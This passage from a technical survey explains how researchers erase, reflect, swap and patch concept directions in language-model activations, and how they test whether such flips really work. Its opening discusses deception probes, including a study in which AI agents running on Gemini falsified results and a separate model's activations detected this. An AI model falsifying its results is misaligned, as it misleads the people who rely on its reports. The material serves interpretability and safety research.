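A detector could pass all of these tests even if it reads information that the model never uses. In *AgentDecept*, the agents that falsified results ran on Google's Gemini, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of the agents' actions, so nothing in GLM's activations could have caused the falsification. The AUC of 0.979 shows that the transcripts contain signs of falsification and that GLM's activations preserve them.

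Detection accuracy does not show whether a direction affects the model's output, even when the activations come from the model that acted. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted a deception probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated this. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encoded deception, depending on the model. A detector can work with any one of them, whether or not that direction affects the output. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that English is trivial to tell from Chinese because the characters differ, and that this gives no reason to expect a direction that separates the two languages to turn an English answer into a Chinese one.

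## Reversing a concept: erasure, reflection and directed swaps

A researcher might test whether a direction affects a model's output by using it to remove a concept, switch the concept between present and absent, or replace it with another, such as horses with motorcycles. The formulas for these edits look alike, and a small mistake in one can leave a concept half reversed.

### Where each edit sends the scores

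Suppose texts with a concept have an average score of 5 along a direction w of length one, and texts without it have an average score of −1, so the midpoint is 2. The table gives each group's average score after each of several edits.

| Edit | New score | Texts with the concept | Texts without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | s | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Erase | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reflect about the middle | 4 − s | −1 | 5 | −6 |
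| Reflect about zero | −s | −5 | 1 | −6 |
| Add −6 | s − 6 | −1 | −7 | 6 |

Only reflection about the middle gives each group the other's average, as a flip should.

Reflection about zero, h′ = h − 2(w·h)w, is simpler because it does not require measuring the middle. In this example it gives the wrong result for both groups. Texts with the concept overshoot to −5, and texts without it only reach 1, which is still on their own side of the middle. The formula works if the two groups lie equally far from zero on opposite sides. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) states the assumption behind it, that a positive amount of a direction means the concept is present and a negative amount means its negation or its opposite, where it has one. In a real activation, the rest of the text can also add to the score, so zero need not be the neutral point.

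Adding −6 moves the first group to the right place and moves the second to −7. The gap between the groups is still 6, but a flip has to reverse it.

If the aim is only to make texts with the concept look like texts without it, one can add −6 to the first group and leave the second alone. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) covers edits of this kind that are affine, meaning they multiply the activation by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. It proves that, among affine edits that change only the texts with the concept and give both groups the same average, a plain shift by the difference between the averages changes the activations least. The shift also preserves the order within the group. A text that scored 7 moves to 1 and remains above its group's average, whereas reflection about the middle would send it to −3, below the average. However, a detector has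 to select the texts to shift, so each of its errors becomes an error in the edit.

### Erasing a concept

To extend the example to whole activations, label each text Z = 1 if it has the concept and Z = 0 if it does not. The covariance Cov(h, Z) is a vector that records how much each number in the activation rises or falls with the label. If a share p of the texts has the concept, this vector equals p(1 − p)d, where d is the mean difference. Erasure requires an edit f with

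Cov(f(h), Z) = 0

which means that both groups have the same average activation after the edit. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this condition is necessary and sufficient to defeat linear detectors. A linear detector's average score for a group is the same as its score for the group's average activation. If the group averages coincide, so do the average scores. Under the convex losses that people normally use to train detectors, any spread of scores around that average can only make the loss worse. The detector therefore does best by ignoring the activation and giving every text the same score.

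Many edits meet the condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit that does so with the smallest average squared change. It has three steps. The first, whitening, rotates and stretches the activations until they vary equally in every direction and no two of their numbers are correlated. The second removes the direction that separates the groups in this new space, and the third undoes the whitening. In matrix form,

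h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average of all activations, W whitens, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and P projects onto the whitened mean difference. For one concept with two values, this reduces to

a(h) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

h′ = h − a(h)d

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all activations. The number a(h) measures how much of the concept h contains, on a scale where the two groups' averages differ by 1. LEACE thus uses two directions. It measures the concept along Σ⁻¹d, the tilted direction that logistic regression finds under idealised conditions, and subtracts it along d.

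A small case shows what whitening contributes. Let activations have two numbers, x and y, and an overall average of (0, 0). Toxic comments average (1, 0) and harmless ones (−1, 0), so only x differs between the groups. But x and y are correlated, with

Σ = [2 1; 1 2]

Plain projection sets x to zero and turns the activation (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE turns it into (1, 2), because it replaces x with y/2, the best linear guess of x from y. On average, y does not vary with toxicity, so neither does y/2, and LEACE can keep that part of x. Both edits make the group averages equal, but the average squared change is 1.5 for LEACE and 2 for plain projection.

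Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's activations for short biographies. After they erased gender, logistic regression could predict it no better than chance, while a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

Shrinking the gap between the groups' scores does not erase the concept. If scores of 5 and −1 become 3.5 and 0.5, a newly trained detector can adjust its weights and threshold and do as well as before. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports this for seven concepts in three models, where new linear detectors had an average AUC of 0.928 both before and after the gap was reduced. A flip also leaves the concept detectable, because the groups remain as far apart as before.

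Even exact erasure leaves some information behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that two groups with equal average scores can still have an AUC other than 0.5. Suppose three texts with the concept score 3, 0 and 0, and three without it all score 1. Both groups average 1, but the text with the concept scores higher in only three of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.33. Nonlinear detectors can exploit many more differences of this kind. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that also defends against these detectors, but it makes the concept harder to recover only by keeping fewer of the activation's dimensions.

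Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent from a model of astronomical data. Within one attention step, linear detectors could recover the measure nearly as well as without the erasure.

Belrose and colleagues deal with this by erasing the concept at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have changed. Erasing parts of speech this way in LLaMA-7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69, so the model evidently relies on linear information about parts of speech. An older erasure method that does not adjust for correlations raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A researcher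 using only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on the concept.

Erasing a narrower concept gave a less clear result. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) erased "horse" from Llama-2-7B-chat and asked it questions about horses. A judge model rated how much the answers concerned horses on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score fell only from 8.6 to 8.5. The researchers edited only the outputs of the attention layers, so the word could probably still reach later layers through the MLPs and the original token vectors. Subtracting three times as much lowered the score to 0.2, but it also lowered the dog score for answers about dogs from 8.7 to 4.0. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same change lowered the horse score to 0.6 and left the dog score at 8.6. Neither model's result with the tripled subtraction is evidence about erasure, because tripling moves each group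 past the other's old position. In the numerical example, it would turn 5 into −4 and −1 into 8.

### Reflection with correlated activations

Gaintseva and colleagues extend the theory from erasure to flips. Their condition for a flip keeps the size of the covariance and reverses its sign:

Cov(f(h), Z) = −Cov(h, Z)

The affine edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change, which they call LEACE-Switch, subtracts exactly twice as much as LEACE:

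h′ = h − 2W⁺PW(h − μ)

or, for one concept, h′ = h − 2a(h)d. In the case with two correlated numbers, it sends (3, 2) to (−1, 2), while plain reflection sends it to (−3, 2). Both exchange the group averages, but plain reflection also reverses the part of x that comes from y.

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain reflection is the special case of LEACE-Switch in which the activations are already centred and whitened (zero mean and identity covariance matrix Σ) and the direction w has length one. Under the same assumptions, the simple projection h − (w·h)w is a special case of LEACE. In practice, a somewhat weaker condition is enough. Plain reflection is optimal on centred activations whenever Σ⁻¹d points the same way as the mean difference d, so that d is also the best direction for measuring the concept.

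The covariance condition does not guarantee that the groups trade places. Reflection about zero meets it in the numerical example, since it turns a gap of 6 into −6. LEACE-Switch reflects about the overall average μ, because this changes the activations least. But μ is midway between the group averages only if the groups are the same size. If a tenth of the texts have the concept, the overall average score is −0.4, and the reflection sends 5 to −5.8 and −1 to 0.2. The gap is exactly reversed, but neither group lands where the other was. To make the groups trade places, one can reflect about the midpoint of their averages or compute μ from equal numbers of texts from each group.

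### Directed swaps and unwanted symmetry

True and false statements can make up a whole dataset, but most texts are about neither horses nor motorcycles, and a horse has no clear opposite. To turn horses into motorcycles, people often define a direction with horses at one end and motorcycles at the other, then reflect along it. The same reflection also turns motorcycles into horses.

For a one-way change, Gaintseva and colleagues use two labels. Z₁ marks the source concept, horses, and Z₂ the target, motorcycles. They require

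Cov(f(h), Z₁) = Cov(h, Z₂)

so that after the edit, activations vary with the horse label in the way that they used to vary with the motorcycle label. They call the optimal affine edit MidSteer. Its general form, using W as before to whiten, is

h′ = h + W⁺(WC₂ − WC₁)(WC₁)⁺W(h − μ)

where C₁ and C₂ are the two covariances Cov(h, Z₁) and Cov(h, Z₂), and the superscript + marks a pseudoinverse, a generalised form of the matrix inverse. For a single pair of concepts, writing the covariances as vectors c₁ and c₂, this becomes

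h′ = h + [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)] (c₂ − c₁)

The fraction measures how much of the source concept the activation contains, compared with an average text. The edit replaces that amount of the source direction with the same amount of the target direction. If c₂ is zero, nothing replaces the source and the formula becomes LEACE. If Z₂ is the absence of Z₁, then c₂ = −c₁ and the formula becomes LEACE-Switch, so MidSteer has no one-way version of a true/false flip. A one-way flip still requires choosing which texts to edit.

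Suppose activations are centred and whitened, and average (4, 0) for horses and (0, 4) for motorcycles. Reflection swaps the two numbers, so each group takes the other's place. MidSteer adds the first number to the second and sets the first to 0. This sends horses to (0, 4) and leaves motorcycles unchanged, because their first number is already 0.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested this on SDXL, an open image generator, using ten images for each of 80 prompt templates. They scored the images with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. The table shows the scores for "horse" and "motorcycle" at the strength the theory prescribes for each method.

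| Method | Horse prompts: horse | Horse prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: horse | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Plain reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

Plain reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer turn horses into motorcycles about equally well, so telling them apart requires testing motorcycle prompts too. On those prompts, the motorcycle score falls to about 53 under plain reflection and LEACE-Switch, and the images show horses instead. Under MidSteer, the score stays at 70.7.

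MidSteer can still alter concepts that resemble the source. At three times the prescribed strength, the cow score on cow prompts fell from 72.7 to 51.0, and the motorcycle score on those prompts rose from 41.5 to 66.7. The toy example suggests why. If cows average (1, 0) because they resemble horses, the prescribed edit moves them to (0, 1), but an edit three times as strong moves them to (−2, 3), close to where motorcycles are.

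The symmetry looks much the same in language models. When asked for a short story about a motorcycle, Qwen2.5-14B wrote about "an old stallion named Max" under plain reflection and about "a motorcycle named Racer" under MidSteer. But MidSteer's prescribed strength of 1 was too weak to change the text. On horse prompts at that strength, GPT-4o-mini scored Llama-2-7B-chat's output 9.7 out of 10 for horse and 0.1 for motorcycle. At strength 3, the scores were 0.1 and 9.5. On motorcycle prompts at strength 3, the motorcycle score was 9.8 under MidSteer, 4.4 under plain reflection and 3.4 under LEACE-Switch. The theory does not guarantee this advantage, because an edit at strength 3 no longer satisfies the condition for which MidSteer is optimal.

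### From toxicity to helpfulness

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness, a swap with more practical value. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They measured the toxicity of its continuations with the Detoxify classifier and helpfulness with the ArmoRM reward model. To check for side effects, they had a judge model rate, from 0 to 10, how well answers about sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics kept to their subject. The last column of the table averages those ratings.

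| Method | Strength | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain reflection | 3 | 0.369 | 0.102 | 8.45 |
| Plain reflection | 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 3 | 0.344 | 0.117 | 8.47 |
| LEACE-Switch | 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

At strength 5, MidSteer lowered toxicity by about a quarter and left the unrelated concepts intact. Plain reflection at that strength did not reduce toxicity and ruined the answers on other subjects. LEACE-Switch also avoided this damage, so accounting for the average and the correlations greatly reduced side effects.

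These results fall short of a swap because MidSteer made the model less toxic without making it more helpful. Its helpfulness score never rose above 0.118. Toxicity also did not fall steadily as strength increased. It was 0.309 at strength 3, 0.330 at strength 4 and 0.281 at strength 5.

MidSteer's advantage disappeared on Qwen2.5-14B. The unedited model had a toxicity score of 0.265. MidSteer raised it slightly at strengths 1 to 3, and its best score was 0.245, compared with 0.244 for LEACE-Switch and 0.239 for plain reflection. Plain reflection reached its best score only at strength 5, where it again damaged helpfulness and the unrelated concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues give no error margins for these scores, and differences of one or two hundredths may be noise. The evidence for reducing toxicity with MidSteer therefore comes from one older model.

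A similar experiment on SDXL came closer to exchanging one concept for the other. Switching violence to peace at strength 5 lowered the violence score of images from violent prompts from 61.1 to 52.8 and raised their peace score from 48.0 to 73.5. Plain reflection lowered the violence score slightly further, to 51.9, but raised the peace score only to 64.3.

### Replacing activations from another run

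Researchers can also flip a concept by taking an activation from a text where the concept has the other value and inserting it into the original run, as Marks and Tegmark did with their prompts about Chicago and Toronto. This method, activation patching, requires no formula for the opposite value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that it is also called an interchange intervention or causal tracing.

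*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which the model completes "The Colosseum is in" after one of its activations is replaced with one from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the city in this context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

Replacing a whole activation changes everything that differs between the two prompts, including the monument. To change one concept, researchers can replace only the part of the activation that lies along its direction. If g is the activation from the other run,

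h′ = h + (w·g − w·h)w

In the numerical example, a text that scores 5 takes on the other text's score, perhaps −1 or −2, and keeps the rest of its activation. For concepts that need several directions, the formula becomes h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rg − Rh), where the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length one. Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced this form in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Researchers can also learn R by searching for the subspace whose replacement makes the expected new answer most probable, as *ReFT* (2024) describes. Unlike probe training, which selects a direction by how well it predicts a label, this search selects directions by their effect on the output.

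An earlier method, AlterRep, constructed the altered activation instead of taking it from another run. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) used it to test whether a model relies on information about relative clauses to predict words. The method splits an activation into a part that predicts the feature and a part that does not, and changes only the first. If the predictions then shift as English grammar requires, the model uses the feature.

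The main argument for replacement over reflection is that replacement uses real values. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that patching sets parts of a model only to values they would take on some input, unlike adding noise or a constant. This argument is weaker when researchers replace only some directions. If two quantities always rise together in ordinary activations, replacing one creates a combination the model never produces. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of intervention take activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, or it can switch on parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive, so that an experiment appears to confirm a mechanism the model does not normally use. Researchers dispute how often this happens, according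 to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing a subspace can succeed through a pathway that is normally inactive, and Wu and colleagues questioned how common that is.

Replacing activations at a few places may also reverse only a small part of an effect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) changed a prompt and then patched activations at two groups of tokens that seemed to carry the change. This recovered 16.2 per cent of the effect in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3 per cent in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The output moved in the expected direction, but most of the effect must have passed through other activations.

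Replacement needs a second text for every text it edits, and the two should match in everything except the concept. Researchers can write such pairs for an experiment, but a deployed model rarely has a matched text for what a user has just typed. Reflection and MidSteer need paired or labelled texts only once, to estimate the averages and covariances. Both are affine, so a developer can then build them into the model's weights, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

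## Testing whether a flip worked

To test a flip, researchers first predict the answer the model should give if one concept changed and everything else stayed the same. If a model judges "Chicago is in Canada" to be false, flipping the truth concept should make it answer TRUE. They then make the edit on many prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model gives the predicted answer. Making the prediction before the edit matters because almost any large edit changes a model's output, and a change is easy to explain afterwards.

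The flip rate should include every prompt that the model answered correctly before the edit, even if its output afterwards is unreadable. Suppose researchers test an edit on 200 such prompts and get 40 readable answers, 36 of them as predicted. The flip rate is 18 per cent, but it would seem to be 90 per cent if they dropped the unreadable outputs.

### Flipping in both directions

An edit that makes a model answer "no" to everything turns every "yes" into a "no", so researchers also check that the edit turns "no" into "yes". The table gives the flip rates to expect on questions with two possible answers.

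| Effect of the edit | Yes to no | No to yes |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the concept | near 100% | near 100% |
| Makes the model always answer "no" | 100% | 0% |
| Makes the model guess | about 50% | about 50% |
| Does nothing | 0% | 0% |

The rates for the two directions need to be reported separately, because a model that always answers "no" and a model that guesses at random both average 50 per cent across them. If the edit adds a vector instead of reflecting the activation, testing the other direction means subtracting the same vector.

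### Why erasure is a different test

While erasing a concept tests whether the model's answer depends on its signal, a flip tests whether changing that signal is enough to change the answer when the rest of the prompt still supports the original one.

Erasing a signal and reversing it can give different results. If a model stores the same information in two places, it might answer correctly after researchers erase one copy. Writing the opposite value into that copy could still change the answer if later layers give it enough weight. In other cases, the model can't answer correctly without a signal, but reversing the signal has little effect because the answer also depends on other information.

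Erasing a concept also leads to a vaguer prediction than flipping it. A model with no information about truth has to guess or fall back on a default, and on a yes-or-no question half of its guesses will match the answer predicted for a flip. When there are many possible answers, we can predict a particular new answer if one concept replaces another, but after erasure we can predict only that the original answer will become less likely.

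Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested such predictions early on in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), where they edited the activations of a model trained on Othello games to change the colour of a single disc. The rules determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so each edit had a precise predicted result. The model's preferred moves largely matched these predictions, even for positions that no legal game could reach. In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg made similar edits by moving activations along linear directions for the current player's and the opponent's discs.

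### Yes-or-no answers during written reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) flipped yes-or-no answers in five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models wrote out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. The four tasks were spotting anachronisms, judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

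The researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers at the last token before the reasoning began. On new questions, this direction predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social acceptability. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic, where the models gained most from reasoning and probably worked out more of the answer during it.

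To flip an answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe direction to the activation of every token the model generated, at the layer where the AUC was highest. They used questions that the model had correctly answered "yes" or "no", and pushed towards the opposite answer. They varied the strength from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. As a control, they drew a random direction for each question, perpendicular to the probe direction and of the same length, and added it at the same strengths.

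The probe direction flipped more answers than the random directions for every model and task. The random directions also flipped many answers, generally levelling off near 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. The gap was widest in the largest models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, because random directions flipped fewer of their answers, while the probe direction worked about equally well in all five models. The control used only 50 questions at a time, so a measured rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 37 to 63 per cent.

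It is unclear how adding the vector changes the answer. The researchers added it at every token, including those that state the answer, so it may work partly by making "yes" more likely there. Stopping the addition just before the final answer would test this.

The same method failed on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before it answers. For anachronisms, a probe on the activation before the reasoning predicted the answer with an AUC above 0.9, but pushing along the probe direction flipped hardly more answers than pushing along a random one.

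### Swapping in another concept

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) tested flips between concepts that have no natural opposite. One prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. To answer "event horizon", the model first has to work out that the object is a black hole, which the prompt never names. Each prompt has a partner that asks for the same property of a different concept. A partner for this one might ask for the boundary around the smallest unit of life. If researchers replace "black hole" with "living cell" inside the model, the original prompt should produce "cell membrane".

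To find a concept's direction, Gong and colleagues ask the model to keep the concept in mind and follow this with a sentence about Paris being the capital of France. They average the activations at selected tokens of that sentence, after subtracting a background average for each position. The direction therefore comes from the concept's name alone, before any swap. With u_C as the old concept's direction and u_D as the new one's, both of length one, the full swap is

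h′ = h − (u_C·h)u_C + βu_D

The edit removes the old concept from the last 12 tokens of the prompt and adds the new one at the last few tokens, over several layers. The amount added, β, is the size of the new concept's component in the partner prompt, so nobody tunes the strength to improve the result.

The researchers ran 1,200 pairs in both directions on each of five models, for 2,400 trials per model. The table gives results for the models with the highest and lowest success rates, as percentages of trials. "New" means the predicted answer was among the model's ten most likely continuations, and "old" means the original answer was still among them. In a clean swap, the new answer is in the top ten and the old one is not.

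| Edit | Llama-3.3-70B: new | Old | Clean swap | Qwen3.6-27B: new | Old | Clean swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove old concept, add new one | 60.2 | 3.8 | 59.0 | 27.6 | 31.8 | 15.7 |
| Add new concept only | 58.0 | 8.3 | 54.9 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 6.8 |
| Remove old concept only | 5.4 | 41.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 43.2 | 1.2 |
| Add a random direction | 1.7 | 92.7 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 96.8 | 1.1 |

Removing the old concept pushed the old answer out of the top ten in more than half of the trials but hardly ever brought in the new one. The models evidently used the removed signal, but removing it did not determine which answer replaced the old one. In Llama, most of the effect came from adding the new concept. In Qwen, removing the old concept as well more than doubled the share of clean swaps.

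A place in the top ten is a lenient standard, and the share of trials in which the new answer became the model's first choice may be much lower. The random control only adds a vector, so it is a fair comparison for the second row but not for the removals. A control for the removals would remove an equally large part of the activation along an unrelated direction.

### Reversing the input instead

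Researchers also use "flip" for a change to the text a model reads. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) wrote 100 sets of prompts, each covering good, bad and neutral news. In one set, the speaker has been accepted to a PhD programme, rejected from it, or emailed about it. Each prompt's score measures how strongly the model's next-word probabilities favour words such as "congratulations" over words such as "sorry". A set counts as a flip if the good news scores above the neutral prompt and the bad news scores below it. The flip rate was 69 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B, 80 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 85 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B.

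Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50 per cent, but a flip requires both scores to move the right way, which would happen in 25 per cent of sets if each moved up or down at random. If a model reacted only to the topic, its scores would move the same way for good and bad news, and it would almost never produce a flip. The results are therefore further above chance than Venkatesh claims. However, they add little to the separate accuracies for good and bad news, since multiplying those gives 70, 79 and 85 per cent.

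This test shows that the models respond differently to good and bad news, but not which activations produce the difference. A model that only reacted to the word "rejected" would pass. To test a flip inside the model, researchers would leave "accepted" in the prompt, reverse the activation and see whether the model offers sympathy. In a separate experiment, Venkatesh added a good-news direction to the activations at strength 10, which raised the scores of 92 to 100 per cent of neutral prompts. Subtracting it lowered the scores of 70 to 84 per cent. This was steering rather than flipping, because the prompts had no good or bad news to reverse.

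### Broken models

A model too damaged to reason will still give the predicted answer to about half of all yes-or-no questions. Researchers can measure how much of the flip rate comes from such damage by repeating the test with random directions of the same length, applied at the same strength. Only flips above that random rate are evidence about the concept. The concept's effect is easier to distinguish from damage when questions have many possible answers, because a damaged model is less likely to give the predicted one by chance. In Gong and colleagues' trials, random directions brought the predicted answer into the top ten less than 5 per cent of the time.

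The text around the answer can also show whether steering damaged the model. In one of Cox and colleagues' examples, a model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When they steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues argue that a model must still be able to reason to invent a premise that fits the new answer, so such cases are evidence against general collapse.

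They had a judge model classify the reasoning behind the flipped answers. In 47 of 200 randomly sampled cases, a false premise led to the wrong answer, as with Messi. In 40, the premises were true but the conclusion contradicted them. Another 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. The judge had wrongly marked the reasoning in the last 5 as sound. More than half of the sample thus had the kind of reasoning one would expect from a damaged model. The share of such cases rose with the strength of the push, so flips at low strengths are better evidence.

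### Unused pathways

An edit can leave a model coherent and produce the predicted answer, yet work through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that returns its input, x. The network computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input through to the output.

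Suppose the network runs on the input 1, which gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1). Researchers replace the part along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from a run on the input 5. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of a normal run on the input 5, but the third number has not changed. The edit used the difference in the first number between the two runs to change the second number from 0 to 2.

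A random-direction control would probably miss this, because few random directions combine two such parts in the right way. A search that picks directions by their effect on the output can find one easily. Makelov and colleagues ran one such search, distributed alignment search, on GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived, John gave the milk to" with "Mary". They looked for a direction that represents the order of the two names. Replacing its value with the value from a sentence with the names reversed should make the model choose "John".

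They searched inside the MLP and in the residual stream, both at layer 8. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task, and at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect on its output. "Shift" in the table is the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A shift of 100 per cent means the preference has disappeared.

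| What the researchers replaced | MLP: shift | MLP: flip rate | Residual stream: shift | Residual stream: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect. Replacing the whole activation even made the correct name slightly more likely. The paper concluded that the learned direction worked by activating a dormant pathway. As further evidence, it reported an even stronger effect from a direction found after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, which left no learned mechanism in the MLP. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks.

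Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part can also make a sound direction fail. In their example, the direction (0, 0, 1) in the tiny network picks out the number that carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

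That result holds only if the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to length one, as the formula for replacing a component requires, makes it move the output to 5 again, but the misleading direction then passes too. This happens because the network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden numbers, so both directions have the same connected part once rescaled. We therefore can't tell from this tiny network whether the check works in a real model.

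Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. The model gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right, so they regard a flip rate of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything that needs explaining. They also point out that log-odds can shift a lot without changing any answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about 50 per cent, but the model chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues consider such shifts important because several parts of a model often share a task, and three parts with this effect would together reverse the answer.

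In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction learned this way may not work for any other facts, and that it must be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. The two groups agree on searching for directions in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend it because every update to a token's activation has to pass through it, and Wu and colleagues' own search there reached a flip rate of 70 per cent.

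Even in the residual stream, replacing only the part of the activation along the learned direction flipped more answers than replacing the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of replacing perpendicular parts add up to the effect of replacing everything. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must have an effect of −2. A search that favors larger effects will pick out such a part, whether or not it isolates the concept well.

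On film reviews, a direction learned in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of rewarding ever larger effects. Studies that learn a direction from its effects should therefore also report the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place.

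It is hard to know how often flips rely on dormant pathways, because nobody knows all the pathways in a real model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* therefore planted some in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The planted pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Half of them could become active if an edit pushed too far along a direction in which activations normally vary, which is a reason to keep edits within the range of natural values. The paper also used distributed alignment search to flip the choice between "he" and "she". For the three types of planted pathway that drive individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful flips relied mainly on the planted pathways.

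The distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one did not expose these cases. On the pronoun task, its AUC was below 0.5 in every model. A better check keeps later neurons within the range they show in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the flip then disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. This check had an AUC of at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed neurons out of their range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC was only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

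In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful flips depended on neuron activity outside the normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful flips on subject–verb agreement depended on such activity, but only when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the information from the search. Detectable dormant pathways therefore seem rare unless the search excludes those directions, though undetectable ones could be more common.

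### Damage to other concepts

A flip can produce the predicted answer and still change things it shouldn't, as plain reflection did when it turned motorcycles into horses. As a control, researchers apply the same edit to questions whose answers should stay the same and count the answers that change. For example, after they flip the truth of "Chicago is in Canada", the model should still be able to name the city in the statement and solve an arithmetic problem as well as before.

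Gong and colleagues' swaps include a partial check of this kind, because the model can reason its way to the predicted answer only if it retains information about which property the prompt asks for. But adding "living cell" might also make "membrane" more likely because the two often occur together. To distinguish reasoning from association, researchers could make the same swap in prompts that ask for different properties and check whether the answers change to match. The existing benchmark allows few such tests because 1,912 of its 2,113 concepts occur only once.

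The control questions also need to cover more than the task at hand. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives artificial examples of edits that cause dormant changes in behaviour, which a few unrelated questions could easily miss.

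## Steering generation by degrees

The distance between two groups of activations determines how far a flip should move each activation. Steering has no such target, so someone has to choose how strongly to steer, and the model then generates hundreds of tokens at that strength.

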